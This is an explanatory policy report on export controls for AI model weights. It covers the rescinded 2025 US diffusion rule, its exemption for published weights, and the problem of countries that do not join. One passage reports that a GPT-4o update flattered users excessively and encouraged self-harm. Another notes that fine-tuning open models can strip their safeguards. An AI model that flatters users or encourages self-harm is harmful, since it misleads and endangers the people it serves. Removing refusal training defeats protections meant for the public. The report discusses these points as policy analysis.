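# National export controls on AI model weights and the problem of countries that do not join

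## Model weights, export law and why one country may not be enough

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are its trained parameters, stored as numbers in a file. Anyone who has the file, the model's design and enough computers can run the model without its developer. An export control on weights is a national rule about who outside the country may receive them. The United States wrote such a control in January 2025 and withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. Any country that tries again faces the same difficulty, because the file is easy to copy and developers in other countries may publish their own weights online.

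### What weights are and what a holder can do with them

A model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule written by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes how developers make one. They first choose the architecture, meaning the operations and their arrangement, and write it as computer code. At this stage the program's outputs are largely meaningless. Developers then train the model by feeding it large quantities of data while an algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts the weights, which make some operations count for more than others. BIS targeted the weights because architectures and supporting code are often public, and a competitor may find it much easier to reconstruct them than to train a new set of weights.

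Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators use it as a rough stand-in for the model's power because a developer can calculate it without testing what the model can do. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a law firm's summary, gives the threshold in the 2025 rule as more than 10^26 operations.

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing. Developers therefore have to decide how much access to give. The most restrictive option is to let nobody outside the company use the model. Developers can give more access by letting people use the model through an app, through an interface that lets their own software send it requests, or through a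 service that also lets them adjust it for their needs. In all these cases the developer keeps the file, and the model is called closed-weight. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1. People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong, since most developers who release weights do not release the training data and training code with them.

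Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model on their own machines without sharing sensitive data with third parties. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples, to handle, for example, legal drafting or a language that large companies neglect. Researchers can study the model's internals. These benefits go largely to people who could never afford to train such a model themselves.

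The same freedom lets a holder remove the safeguards. Developers of closed models rely partly on filters that screen requests and answers from outside the model, and a holder who runs the model on their own hardware can leave those filters out. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can undo that training. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removing them expensive.

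How much effort malicious fine-tuning takes is less settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which removing harmful material from the training data resisted malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also reduce useful abilities. OpenAI also reported that its open-weight gpt-oss models did not reach its thresholds for high capability even after deliberately harmful fine-tuning. These results suggest that a developer can make some releases much safer than others, but such measures give the developer no control after release.

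In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. Removing a model from a site deters many casual users, but determined ones can look for copies stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot fix a flaw in copies that people have already downloaded, because users decide whether to install a new version.

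### Sending, publishing and hosting

"Exporting AI" can mean three different acts, and arguments about export control often slide between them.

A developer may transfer the weights to a particular recipient, such as a customer, a foreign subsidiary or a data centre abroad. The recipient then has a copy and can do everything described above. But the developer knows who the recipient is and can bind it by contract, and a regulator can ask about both before the file moves. (Theft is a transfer without consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of it for model weights as of December 2025, though it doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.)

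Anyone can download published model weights and pass them on, so there is no specific recipient to vet.

With hosted access, the user sends a prompt to the developer's servers and receives an answer, while the weights stay on those servers. The developer can watch for misuse, close an account, change the model or withdraw it. Some of the model's abilities can still be transferred through distillation, in which someone asks a model a vast number of questions and trains another model on the answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a 2026 Harvard Law Review essay, recounts that Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But a distilled model is a new model that somebody had to train, not a copy of the original weights.

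### How export control works

Under most export controls, a government lists sensitive items and requires a licence to send them to some or all destinations. It exempts cases it considers safe and punishes people who export without a required licence.

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes how three US departments divide the work of export control. The State Department controls weapons, the Treasury runs sanctions, and the Commerce Department, through BIS, controls civilian items that also have military uses. BIS does this under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR's best-known application to AI is to advanced computing chips. Since October 2022, BIS has restricted their sale to certain destinations to keep foreign militaries and intelligence services from using them to build advanced AI.

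An exporter first checks whether the EAR cover the item. Under BIS's *Part 734*, they cover everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made items that contain or derive from US items. An item within scope does not necessarily need a licence. The exporter next checks the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code called the export control classification number. Items within scope that match no entry go into a residual class called EAR99. Even these may need a licence if the recipient or the intended use is of concern. The Entity List, for example, names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

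The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* describes three lawful ways to export an item covered by the EAR: without a licence where none is required, under a licence exception, or with a licence. Violations can bring criminal and other penalties. The entry that would have covered model weights was dropped along with the 2025 rule, so US weights that match no other entry would ordinarily be EAR99, and whether they need a licence would depend on who receives them and for what use.

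These regulations define an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so uploading a file to a foreign server is an export, just as mailing a disk abroad is. The one exemption of practical importance for weights covers unclassified technology or software sent or stored abroad, if the sender secures it with strong end-to-end encryption, gives no third party the means of decrypting it, and does not intentionally store it in certain countries, broadly those under a US arms embargo. A company could thus keep an encrypted backup in Ireland without exporting it, but it would lose the exemption if it gave an Irish firm the key.

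An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the EAR treat the release as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* give the example of a US company hiring an Indian national. The company may hire him freely, but it must apply for a licence before showing him technology on the control list that would need one for export to India. US citizens, green card holders and certain refugees do not count as foreign persons. At an AI company, the rule would apply to foreign engineers who handle the weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers a company needs to make its models safer.

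This last application assumes that weights are "technology" in the legal sense. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, the instructions a programmer writes, but not object code, the machine-readable version a computer runs. A file of weights is about as hard for a person to read as object code. But Rozenshtein calls weights "the actual technology item itself", and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, access to them is probably a release of technology.

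Hosted access has traditionally fallen outside these rules. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) answered a company's question about an online store whose foreign customers ran software on the store's servers without downloading it. BIS concluded that no software is exported, because the customer sends data to the server and gets processed data back. It added that such a case might involve an export of technology, so the opinion does not settle every question about what a model's answers contain. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export jurisdiction to remote access, which Rozenshtein reads as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it. The Commerce Department nonetheless ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from two hosted models, and a lawsuit soon challenged the order.

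### Why posting a file can be easier than sending it

Published information and software are outside the EAR. The current text, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, defines unclassified technology or software as "published" when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Release through libraries, open conferences or public websites qualifies. A free app posted online is one of BIS's common examples. Copyright does not count as a restriction, but a developer who released weights on condition that nobody pass them on would have trouble meeting the definition.

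The exclusion covers the act of making something public as well as what is already public. BIS spelled this out for academics in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). Suppose a doctoral thesis covers technology that needs a licence for every country except Canada, and the university library does not make the thesis readily available. The author may need a licence to send a copy to one colleague abroad. But the author needs no licence to send a paper on equally sensitive research to a foreign journal for publication, because the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question".

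In another BIS example, closer to the business of AI, a company wants to share proprietary information with a university group that includes a Chinese researcher. The EAR do not apply if the agreement lets the university publish the information freely, but the company may need a licence if the agreement forbids publication.

The EAR produces an odd result for model weights. A US developer generally needs a licence to send an unpublished model to a foreign firm on the Entity List. If the developer posts the same file on a public website with no limit on copying, the EAR no longer applies to the file, even though anyone, including the listed firm, can then download it and keep it.

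The exclusion has a sensible rationale. BIS observed that anyone can take patent information from the public record and pass it on, so no export control could restrict access to it. Cremean likewise calls it impossible to subject freely available open-source models to export controls. This reasoning is persuasive for files already in circulation but much less so for the first posting, because until then the developer could still have withheld the file.

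The EAR does not exempt every kind of posting. Some published encryption software remains controlled, and posting it on a website that people abroad can reach counts as an export unless the poster takes adequate precautions. Files that a machine can use directly to make a gun also remain controlled when someone posts them online. BIS could in principle control published weights in a similar way, subject to the constitutional limits on licensing publication. It chose not to in the 2025 rule. Weights freely available to the public stayed uncontrolled, according to *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

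### The holdout problem

If a country closed this gap by requiring a licence to publish powerful weights, its law would bind the developers within its reach, but a holdout jurisdiction that allowed the release could still supply the world. A developer might move there, or train or publish there through a subsidiary. A foreign developer with no tie to the restricting country might also release a comparable model; DeepSeek and Alibaba, both Chinese, are already major sources of open weights. One public copy of the weights can serve everyone, including people in the restricting country, whereas a holdout supplying chips or machine tools has to make and ship every unit, so controls on those goods may still keep them scarce. Cremean notes more generally that the United States can limit AI development at home but cannot curtail similar development outside its jurisdiction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus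 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because, once weights are out, the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse the release.

People who accept this description still disagree about what a single state should do. Some think national limits only shift the release of weights to other countries. Others want states to spread open weights rather than restrict them. A third group thinks even a limited delay is worthwhile, and a fourth thinks a few states can act effectively because they control the computing power that advanced AI depends on.

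## The US rule of January 2025: what it controlled, what it exempted and how it ended

The diffusion rule dealt mostly with chips. BIS wanted some control over where anyone outside the United States could build the large computing clusters that frontier training needs, and many of the provisions set quantities and conditions for chip exports. But a foreign organisation that obtained the finished weights of a US model would not need a training cluster, so BIS also controlled the weights.

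BIS issued both as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has reviewed public comments. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, which was also the deadline for comments. BIS wanted to give companies time to study worldwide requirements in a fast-moving industry. The delay also gave the next administration four months to drop the rule before anyone had to comply.

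### Which weights needed a licence

The rule added an entry, ECCN 4E091, to the Commerce Control List for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), BIS did not believe that any existing model met the criteria but expected the most advanced models to do so soon.

Weights the rule covered needed a licence for "any end user in any destination". The requirement applied to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties within a foreign country. A US developer would have needed a licence, or a licence exception, to send its weights to Canada. A Canadian company that received them would have needed the same to pass them to a customer in Mexico or to another company in Canada.

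Few export controls reach close allies in this way, but BIS argued that any copy abroad raises the risk of theft or diversion, even if the holder is trustworthy and the country enforces its own export laws well. Chinese companies had already used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. BIS thought the danger was greater with weights because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. Requiring a licence for every country would let BIS review risky transactions and attach conditions to the rest.

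The law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes a presumption of denial for applications covering most of the world and a presumption of approval for the United States itself and 18 allies. Twelve of the allies are European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The others are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places whose governments had taken steps against diversion and whose firms it expected to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. The list left out Israel, Switzerland, India, Singapore and some EU members, such as Poland and Austria.

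A new licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), often let companies from the listed places export 4E091 weights and advanced chips without applying for a licence. To qualify, a company and its ultimate parent both had to be headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies, so the Paris subsidiary of a Chinese company could not use the exception. The exporter also had to tell the recipient that the item fell under 4E091, which alerted the recipient that passing it on might need a licence too.

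BIS accepted that US developers might need to keep copies of their models abroad to serve foreign customers well. It allowed this but required secure storage in countries where it saw a heightened risk of diversion. Some of the detailed requirements for data centres had a later compliance date, 15 January 2026. These conditions would have given BIS some influence over security where weights were kept, which a plain list of permitted and forbidden countries would not have done.

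The rule placed no new restriction on hosted access. A customer in a country outside the allied list could keep using a controlled model over the internet, as long as the weights stayed in a permitted location. BIS described its strategy as focused on the physical location of weights and large clusters.

Another provision dealt with weights that might leave the country through a customer. A foreign company can set up a US subsidiary and have it rent computing power from a US cloud provider. Nothing leaves the country during training, but the subsidiary then holds weights that its parent abroad presumably wants. BIS therefore added Red Flag 28 to its list of "red flags", the warning signs that oblige an exporter to look more closely at a transaction before going ahead. According to Faegre Drinker, it warned US cloud providers about training models for the US subsidiaries of foreign firms.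 Providers could still take this business, but it became harder for them to claim ignorance if the weights later went abroad without a licence.

### The exemptions

The rule exempted published weights regardless of how much compute was used to train the model, so a model trained with 10^27 operations needed no licence if anyone could download it and pass it on.

BIS also exempted closed models trained with less compute than the most compute-intensive open model. WilmerHale describes the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful models with 'published' weights", but BIS measured power by the number of operations used in training, regardless of how well the models performed.

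In practice, the control's threshold was 10^26 operations or the training compute of the largest published model, whichever was higher. At the start of 2025, 10^26 was the higher figure. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would rise to that level for every closed model in the world. The publisher's location would not matter, because the exemption did not depend on the open model's nationality.

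Because the rule compared models by training compute, publishing a large, inefficiently trained model could free a rival's closed model from the control even if the closed model were far more capable. The rival would only need to have used slightly less compute, with much better methods. Training compute is a tolerable measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but a poor one for deciding that a closed model adds nothing to what is already public.

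The last exemption covered closed models built on open ones, which many companies make by fine-tuning a published model and keeping the result private. Under 4E091 the result was exempt if the additional training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. If the percentage refers to the original training run, it set the higher limit for published models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company could add up to 3 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 3 × 10^26, for example, and keep the new weights outside the control. The fixed allowance of 10^25 applied to smaller published models but seldom mattered, because adding that much would take the total past the main threshold of 10^26 only if the original model had used more than 9 × 10^25. The control still applied to companies that used an open model as the starting point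 for a much larger training run.

### One model, two ways of sending it abroad

Suppose a US firm has trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, when the largest published model took 5 × 10^25. The firm's weights fall under 4E091 because they are unpublished, they are not derived from an open model, and training them took more operations than the threshold and more than any open model.

The firm now wants to place a copy in a data centre in Abu Dhabi. If an Emirati company owns the centre, the firm must apply for a licence, and BIS starts from a presumption of denial because the United Arab Emirates is not on the list of allies. If the firm or another US company owns the centre, the firm may qualify for the exception for US and allied companies, and the main issue becomes the security of the building and its networks. The firm can also keep the weights in Virginia and serve its Gulf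 customers over the internet, for which the rule added no requirements.

Then the firm changes its mind and publishes the weights, which it can do without a licence. The Emirati company and a laboratory in Beijing can both download the file the same afternoon. Sending it to the Emirati company without a licence a month earlier would still have been a violation, because the weights were unpublished then.

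Publication also raises the threshold for other developers' closed models to 3 × 10^26, because the firm's model is now the largest published one.

| Closed model of another US developer | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 operations | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| 2 × 10^26 operations | Controlled | Not controlled |
| 4 × 10^26 operations | Controlled | Controlled |

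The developer in the middle row has changed nothing and its weights are still secret, but it may now send them to the data centre in Abu Dhabi without a licence under 4E091. Other export restrictions would still apply, for example if the recipient were on the Entity List.

### Why BIS left open weights alone

BIS said the exemption for open weights continued its general practice of not requiring licences for published material. It cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, which had advised the government to monitor the risks of open models but not to restrict them for the time being. The Export Control Reform Act directs BIS to control items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, and at the same time to preserve US technological leadership. BIS said that exempting open weights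 and easing the rules for low-risk countries kept the rule narrow, so that it addressed "only the starkest risks identified at the frontier" and left most AI technology alone.

Part of the case for exempting open models rested on the state of the market at the time. The law firm King & Spalding notes in its summary of the rule that closed models had historically been more advanced than open ones. The exemption leaves little of the most important technology uncontrolled and lets BIS concentrate on a handful of companies, but only as long as closed models stay ahead.

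The exemption for published weights seems to have seriously undermined BIS's aim of reducing the chance that countries of concern would obtain the most advanced models. BIS justified its worldwide licence requirement by pointing out that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously", but the same is true of published weights, which nobody has to steal. Under the rule, a Polish company that wanted to keep a frontier model in a guarded data centre in Warsaw would have faced a presumption of denial, while a US developer that wanted to give the same model to everyone, including the Chinese military, would have faced no licence requirement.

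A defender of the rule could plausibly argue that few companies that sell access to closed models would publish their weights to avoid needing a licence. Such a company recovers the hundreds of millions of dollars it spent on a model by charging for access, and publication would destroy much of what it has to sell. Being refused a licence to export the weights to Abu Dhabi would be a poor reason to do that, especially when the company could still serve the same customers from the United States. The argument is weaker for companies that make their money elsewhere and release weights to attract developers or weaken a competitor. They would have published anyway, and the rule did not control published weights.

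The exemption looks more reasonable if the rule's main purpose was to prevent theft. A developer that publishes its model has chosen to give it away, but a spy or a dishonest employee could steal a secret model stored in a foreign data centre. Licence conditions on storage directly address that danger, so they can still be useful even though published models are exempt. BIS also hoped that a staged spread of advanced AI would give the government time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and developers time to build safeguards, before the weights spread widely. A control on closed weights can provide that time only until someone publishes a comparable model.

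BIS seems to have understood this, because the rule exempted closed models smaller than the largest open one. Once a model of a given size is available to everyone, requiring US companies to get licences for smaller closed models would burden them and protect rather little. The exemption applied automatically, whether the open model was Chinese or American, so a foreign developer could have lifted part of a US export control by publishing a large enough model. BIS had in effect conceded that it could not hold US companies to a limit that developers in countries outside the controls had already passed.

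Export controls may still be useful against open models despite that concession. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". The obvious chokepoint in the diffusion rule was the half that dealt with chips, since developers need chips to train a model before they can publish it. The two halves of the rule were never tested together, because it ended before any company had to apply for a licence under 4E091.

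### Weights trained outside the United States

BIS used a foreign direct product rule to apply 4E091 to some models that were neither in the United States nor of US origin, which could include one that a Brazilian company trains in São Paulo. Such a rule extends US control to certain things made abroad with US technology or equipment.

Under earlier rules, an advanced processor made in Taiwan with US equipment can be subject to US export control. The new provision treated model weights trained on such processors as a further product of the same technology. As King & Spalding put it, the control applied to weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology or equipment. A Brazilian company, for example, might have bought a large number of these processors and trained a closed model on them with 2 × 10^26 operations. It would have needed permission from Washington to send the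 weights to a customer in Argentina, even if no American had worked on the model and no part of it had been in the United States.

Under this provision, a developer using chips from the usual supply chain could not have avoided the control simply by training in another country, and companies outside the United States and the 18 allies would have found it hard to get a licence. But foreign weights had the same exemptions as American ones, so the control would no longer have applied if the Brazilian company had published its model. The provision therefore missed foreign developers who released their weights, even though they can make a model available to everyone at once.

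It would also have been hard to enforce directly, because an inspector cannot tell from a file of weights which chips produced it. BIS was more likely to learn about foreign training from the chips' owners. A buyer who used the AIA exception for advanced processors had to certify that it would not, without BIS's permission, rent companies based outside the United States and the 18 allies enough computing power to train a 4E091 model. A data centre in Norway could have bought chips freely on that promise, and would then have had a strong reason to ask a large foreign customer what it was training. Red Flag 28 gave cloud providers in the United States a similar reason to ask. Together, the certification and the red flag would probably have mattered more in practice than a legal claim over the finished weights.

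### How the rule ended

The new administration acted just before the compliance date of 15 May 2025. Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, compared two versions of the announcement in its legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). A PDF dated 12 May said the department had "initiated" a rescission, while the web page of 13 May said it had "announced" one. Both came out before the compliance date, so no exporter ever had to comply.

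The department called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said that it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI innovation. Industry had pressed for the change, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was among the companies that had opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions protests from US partners and allies. Many of those governments objected mainly to the limit on how many chips they could buy. The dispute was much less about weights, but the department rescinded the weight control along with the more unpopular chip policy.

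In a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, Kessler still promised to keep US AI technology from adversaries, as part of a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing it with trusted countries. In guidance issued on the day of the announcement, the department also warned that using the Ascend chips of the Chinese company Huawei anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, and it promised advice on the use of US chips to train Chinese models.

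An announcement cannot repeal a regulation, however, so the diffusion rule's ECCN 4E091 remained in the Code of Federal Regulations for the next 18 months while the department refused to enforce it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) found the position unchanged in the middle of 2026. A company that sent covered weights to the Gulf in that period would have relied on the government's promise not to enforce a licence requirement that still existed. Morrison Foerster add that companies could not be sure whether the parts of the rule that codified earlier BIS guidance still applied.

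Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the Commerce Department should have submitted its announcement to Congress. Federal agencies must submit every new rule before it takes effect so that Congress can reject it. The department replied that it had only begun a process and that nothing was final. In its decision of 12 May 2026, GAO accepted this argument for the planned rescission, which had not yet happened, but not for the refusal to enforce, which applied to everyone and took effect at once. GAO concluded that the refusal was itself a rule and that the department had to submit it to Congress. The decision confirmed that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect a year after the department announced the planned rescission, but did not restore enforcement of the weight control.

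In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, the government promised to rescind portions of the diffusion rule and issue "a more streamlined framework" for sending US AI technology abroad. A replacement came close to publication on 26 February 2026, when BIS submitted a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" for White House review. BIS had withdrawn the rule by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

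BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), stating that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". The new rule mainly restricts the supply of computing power from foreign data centres to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The accompanying press release (BIS, 2026) announced the new controls on remote computing but did not mention the diffusion rule.

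The repeal removed all of the rule's provisions on model weights. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, lists among the deletions ECCN 4E091 and its licence requirement, the provision on weights trained abroad, Red Flag 28 and the definition of "model weights". The repeal also removed the AIA exception. BIS kept some of the provisions on chips, including the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced processors, as Morrison Foerster point out, and a licence exception for chip manufacturing. The United States therefore still claims authority over an advanced chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with US equipment, wherever the chip is going, but no longer over the weights trained on it.

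BIS has not replaced the weight control. As of early December 2026, the Commerce Control List has no entry for the weights of AI models as such, closed or open, and no training threshold above which they need a licence. The November rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS could still amend it.

The government can still act against a single company, as it did with its order to Anthropic in June 2026. Khawam writes that Anthropic switched off Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers worldwide because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. The diffusion rule would have let those customers keep their access, because BIS had chosen not to control hosted models.

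## The view that one country's limits only move release abroad

The diffusion rule exempted published weights, so it provided no evidence on whether a country can keep a powerful model out of circulation by restricting its release. Many critics expect any such attempt to fail because developers in countries that do not join could still release similar models. In their view, the restricting country would give up its own open models without any benefit.

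At its strongest, the argument has four premises:

1. Once one developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
2. Developers in several countries can build models of comparable ability.
3. Copies cross borders at almost no cost, including the border of the country that restricted release.
4. A country that stops its developers from publishing loses influence over the models people use instead, and sees less of what people do with them.

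If all four hold, a national limit does not keep the capability from the public and also has drawbacks. This is true even if the only developers who publish abroad are foreign ones who would have done so anyway, although the argument would be stronger if domestic developers relocated.

The argument combines two claims. The first is that somebody abroad would have published a similar model anyway, and the second is that the limit itself causes more publication or riskier use elsewhere. Counting foreign developers can support the first claim, but the second needs evidence that people changed their behaviour because of a limit.

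### Who holds it

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, set out this argument in a 2024 report, which BIS cited when it exempted open weights. The report's chapter on the government's options, *Policy Approaches*, warns that if other countries able to build powerful models do not restrict them too, "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy". Limits could also push investment and talent towards more permissive countries, and leave the United States and its allies with less control over who gets which weights. NTIA listed these drawbacks alongside the benefits of restriction.

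Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, thinks unilateral restrictions are "unlikely" to "sufficiently contain" the spread of open-weight models from any single jurisdiction. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* predicts that such controls would be "porous and ineffective" because people could get around them through theft or intermediaries. Hoefer (2025), in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, warns, without giving data, that broader US controls may make it harder to see where models go and may lead to "jurisdictional arbitrage", in which companies shift activity to wherever the rules are loosest.

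Much of the industry agrees. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) warns against premature restrictions that "drive innovation overseas", but offers no evidence that restrictions would have this effect. Its signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Many of them publish open models or sell the chips and computing services for running them, so they have a commercial interest in the letter's conclusion.

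Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign the letter and disputes its claim that broad access favours defenders, but he accepts part of the argument. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but thinks the tests would have to be global to be effective, with "even the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) taking part.

### An example with ten developers

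Suppose ten developers can each build a model with a dangerous capability, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of publishing it. The probability that none publishes is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one does. If a government restrains one developer, that chance falls only to 1 − 0.9^9, or about 61 per cent. If six of the ten share a jurisdiction and its government restrains them all, it falls to 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34 per cent.

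The argument's structure comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which considers N agents who can each take an action without the others' consent. Each agent wants to act only if the action would benefit everyone, but has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a beneficial one. If the action is harmful, the chance that at least one agent takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises with N even though no agent is selfish or reckless. If the agents' errors are typically as large as the harm, the chance reaches about half with four agents.

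Bostrom and colleagues describe a general form of the holdout problem when they consider whether agents could solve the problem by deferring to the law. They answer that in international matters, deferring to national laws "would merely create a new unilateralist situation between nations", because the nation with the most favourable view of the action is the most likely to allow it.

A company may publish weights to make money or hurt a rival, whatever it thinks about the common good. The formula applies equally to these motives, provided the decisions are independent. It also does not assume that publication is bad, and someone who thinks open weights do more good than harm would welcome the 65 per cent.

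The view rests on the intuition that restraining one developer among many changes little, as in the drop from 65 to 61 per cent. But a country that hosts most of the capable developers can restrain many at once, which in the example nearly halves the chance of a release. The effect depends on how many capable developers are abroad and how willing they are to publish. In the table below, the restricting country always has six developers, each with a 10 per cent chance of publishing if unrestricted.

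| Developers outside the country | Chance that each of them publishes | Chance of at least one release, no limit | Chance of at least one release, with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 52% | 10% |
| 4 | 2% | 51% | 8% |
| 4 | 10% | 65% | 34% |
| 4 | 50% | 97% | 94% |
| 20 | 10% | 94% | 88% |

One country's limit prevents most releases if the four developers abroad are reluctant to release their weights, but it lowers the chance of release by three percentage points if all four are eager. In the second case, the critics are practically right that the limit only moves release abroad.

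Which row is closest to reality depends on the capability. According to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Their developers publish often, so the chance of a foreign release is close to 1 for anything they can already build, and a US limit would prevent almost nothing. For a capability that only the leading US developers have, the chance is close to 0 until a foreign developer catches up. The same limit could therefore work well when introduced and be useless later, depending on the release lag.

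The chance of a release also grows over time. If all ten developers in the original example faced the same choice every year, the chance of at least one release within three years would be 96 per cent. Restraining six of them would lower it to 72 per cent, a much smaller proportional reduction than in a single year.

A capability may also spread before anyone publishes a comparable model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, only to a small group of organisations. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, soon achieved comparable results on the same codebases by running older open models in parallel. If this is generally possible, more outsiders have the capability than a count of frontier developers would suggest. However, flaws are easier to find in code where someone has just reported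 many, so the episode does not establish that the older models would have found them first.

Gomes cites the US attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, which he says failed because code is easy to copy. Weights are just as easy to copy, but they are much harder to recreate. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, while a foreign developer needs a great many chips to build its own frontier model. The encryption case therefore supports the premises about copying better than the premise that several countries can build comparable models.

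The ten-developer example also gives countries a reason to act together. When the country with six developers acts alone, it lowers the chance of a release from 65 percent to 34 percent, a drop of 31 percentage points. If the other four developers were already restrained, the same limit would lower the chance from 47 percent to zero. A government that does nothing because foreign developers will publish anyway makes restraint less worthwhile for foreign governments and gives them the same excuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a similar difficulty with judging each release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing models, because many small increases can add up to a large one.

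### Where the independence assumption fails

The calculation treats the developers' ten decisions as independent. In practice, several things link them, some of which help the restricting country and some of which work against it.

Chinese developers all answer to one government. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that observers have speculated since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 that Beijing might force developers to close their models. If it did, several of the most important publishers could stop releasing weights at once. Suppose the four outside developers in the example are all Chinese and always make the same choice, with a 10 per cent chance that they publish. They then count as a single developer, and the limit lowers the chance of a release from 52 to 10 per cent, as in the first row of the table.

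Some apparently separate developers also depend on the same weights. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Singapore's national model, the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think and a model published by Rio de Janeiro's city government all build on Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, these developers could keep using the Qwen weights they have, but they would have no newer version to build on. Counting them as three more independent sources would exaggerate how many developers a US limit would leave unrestricted.

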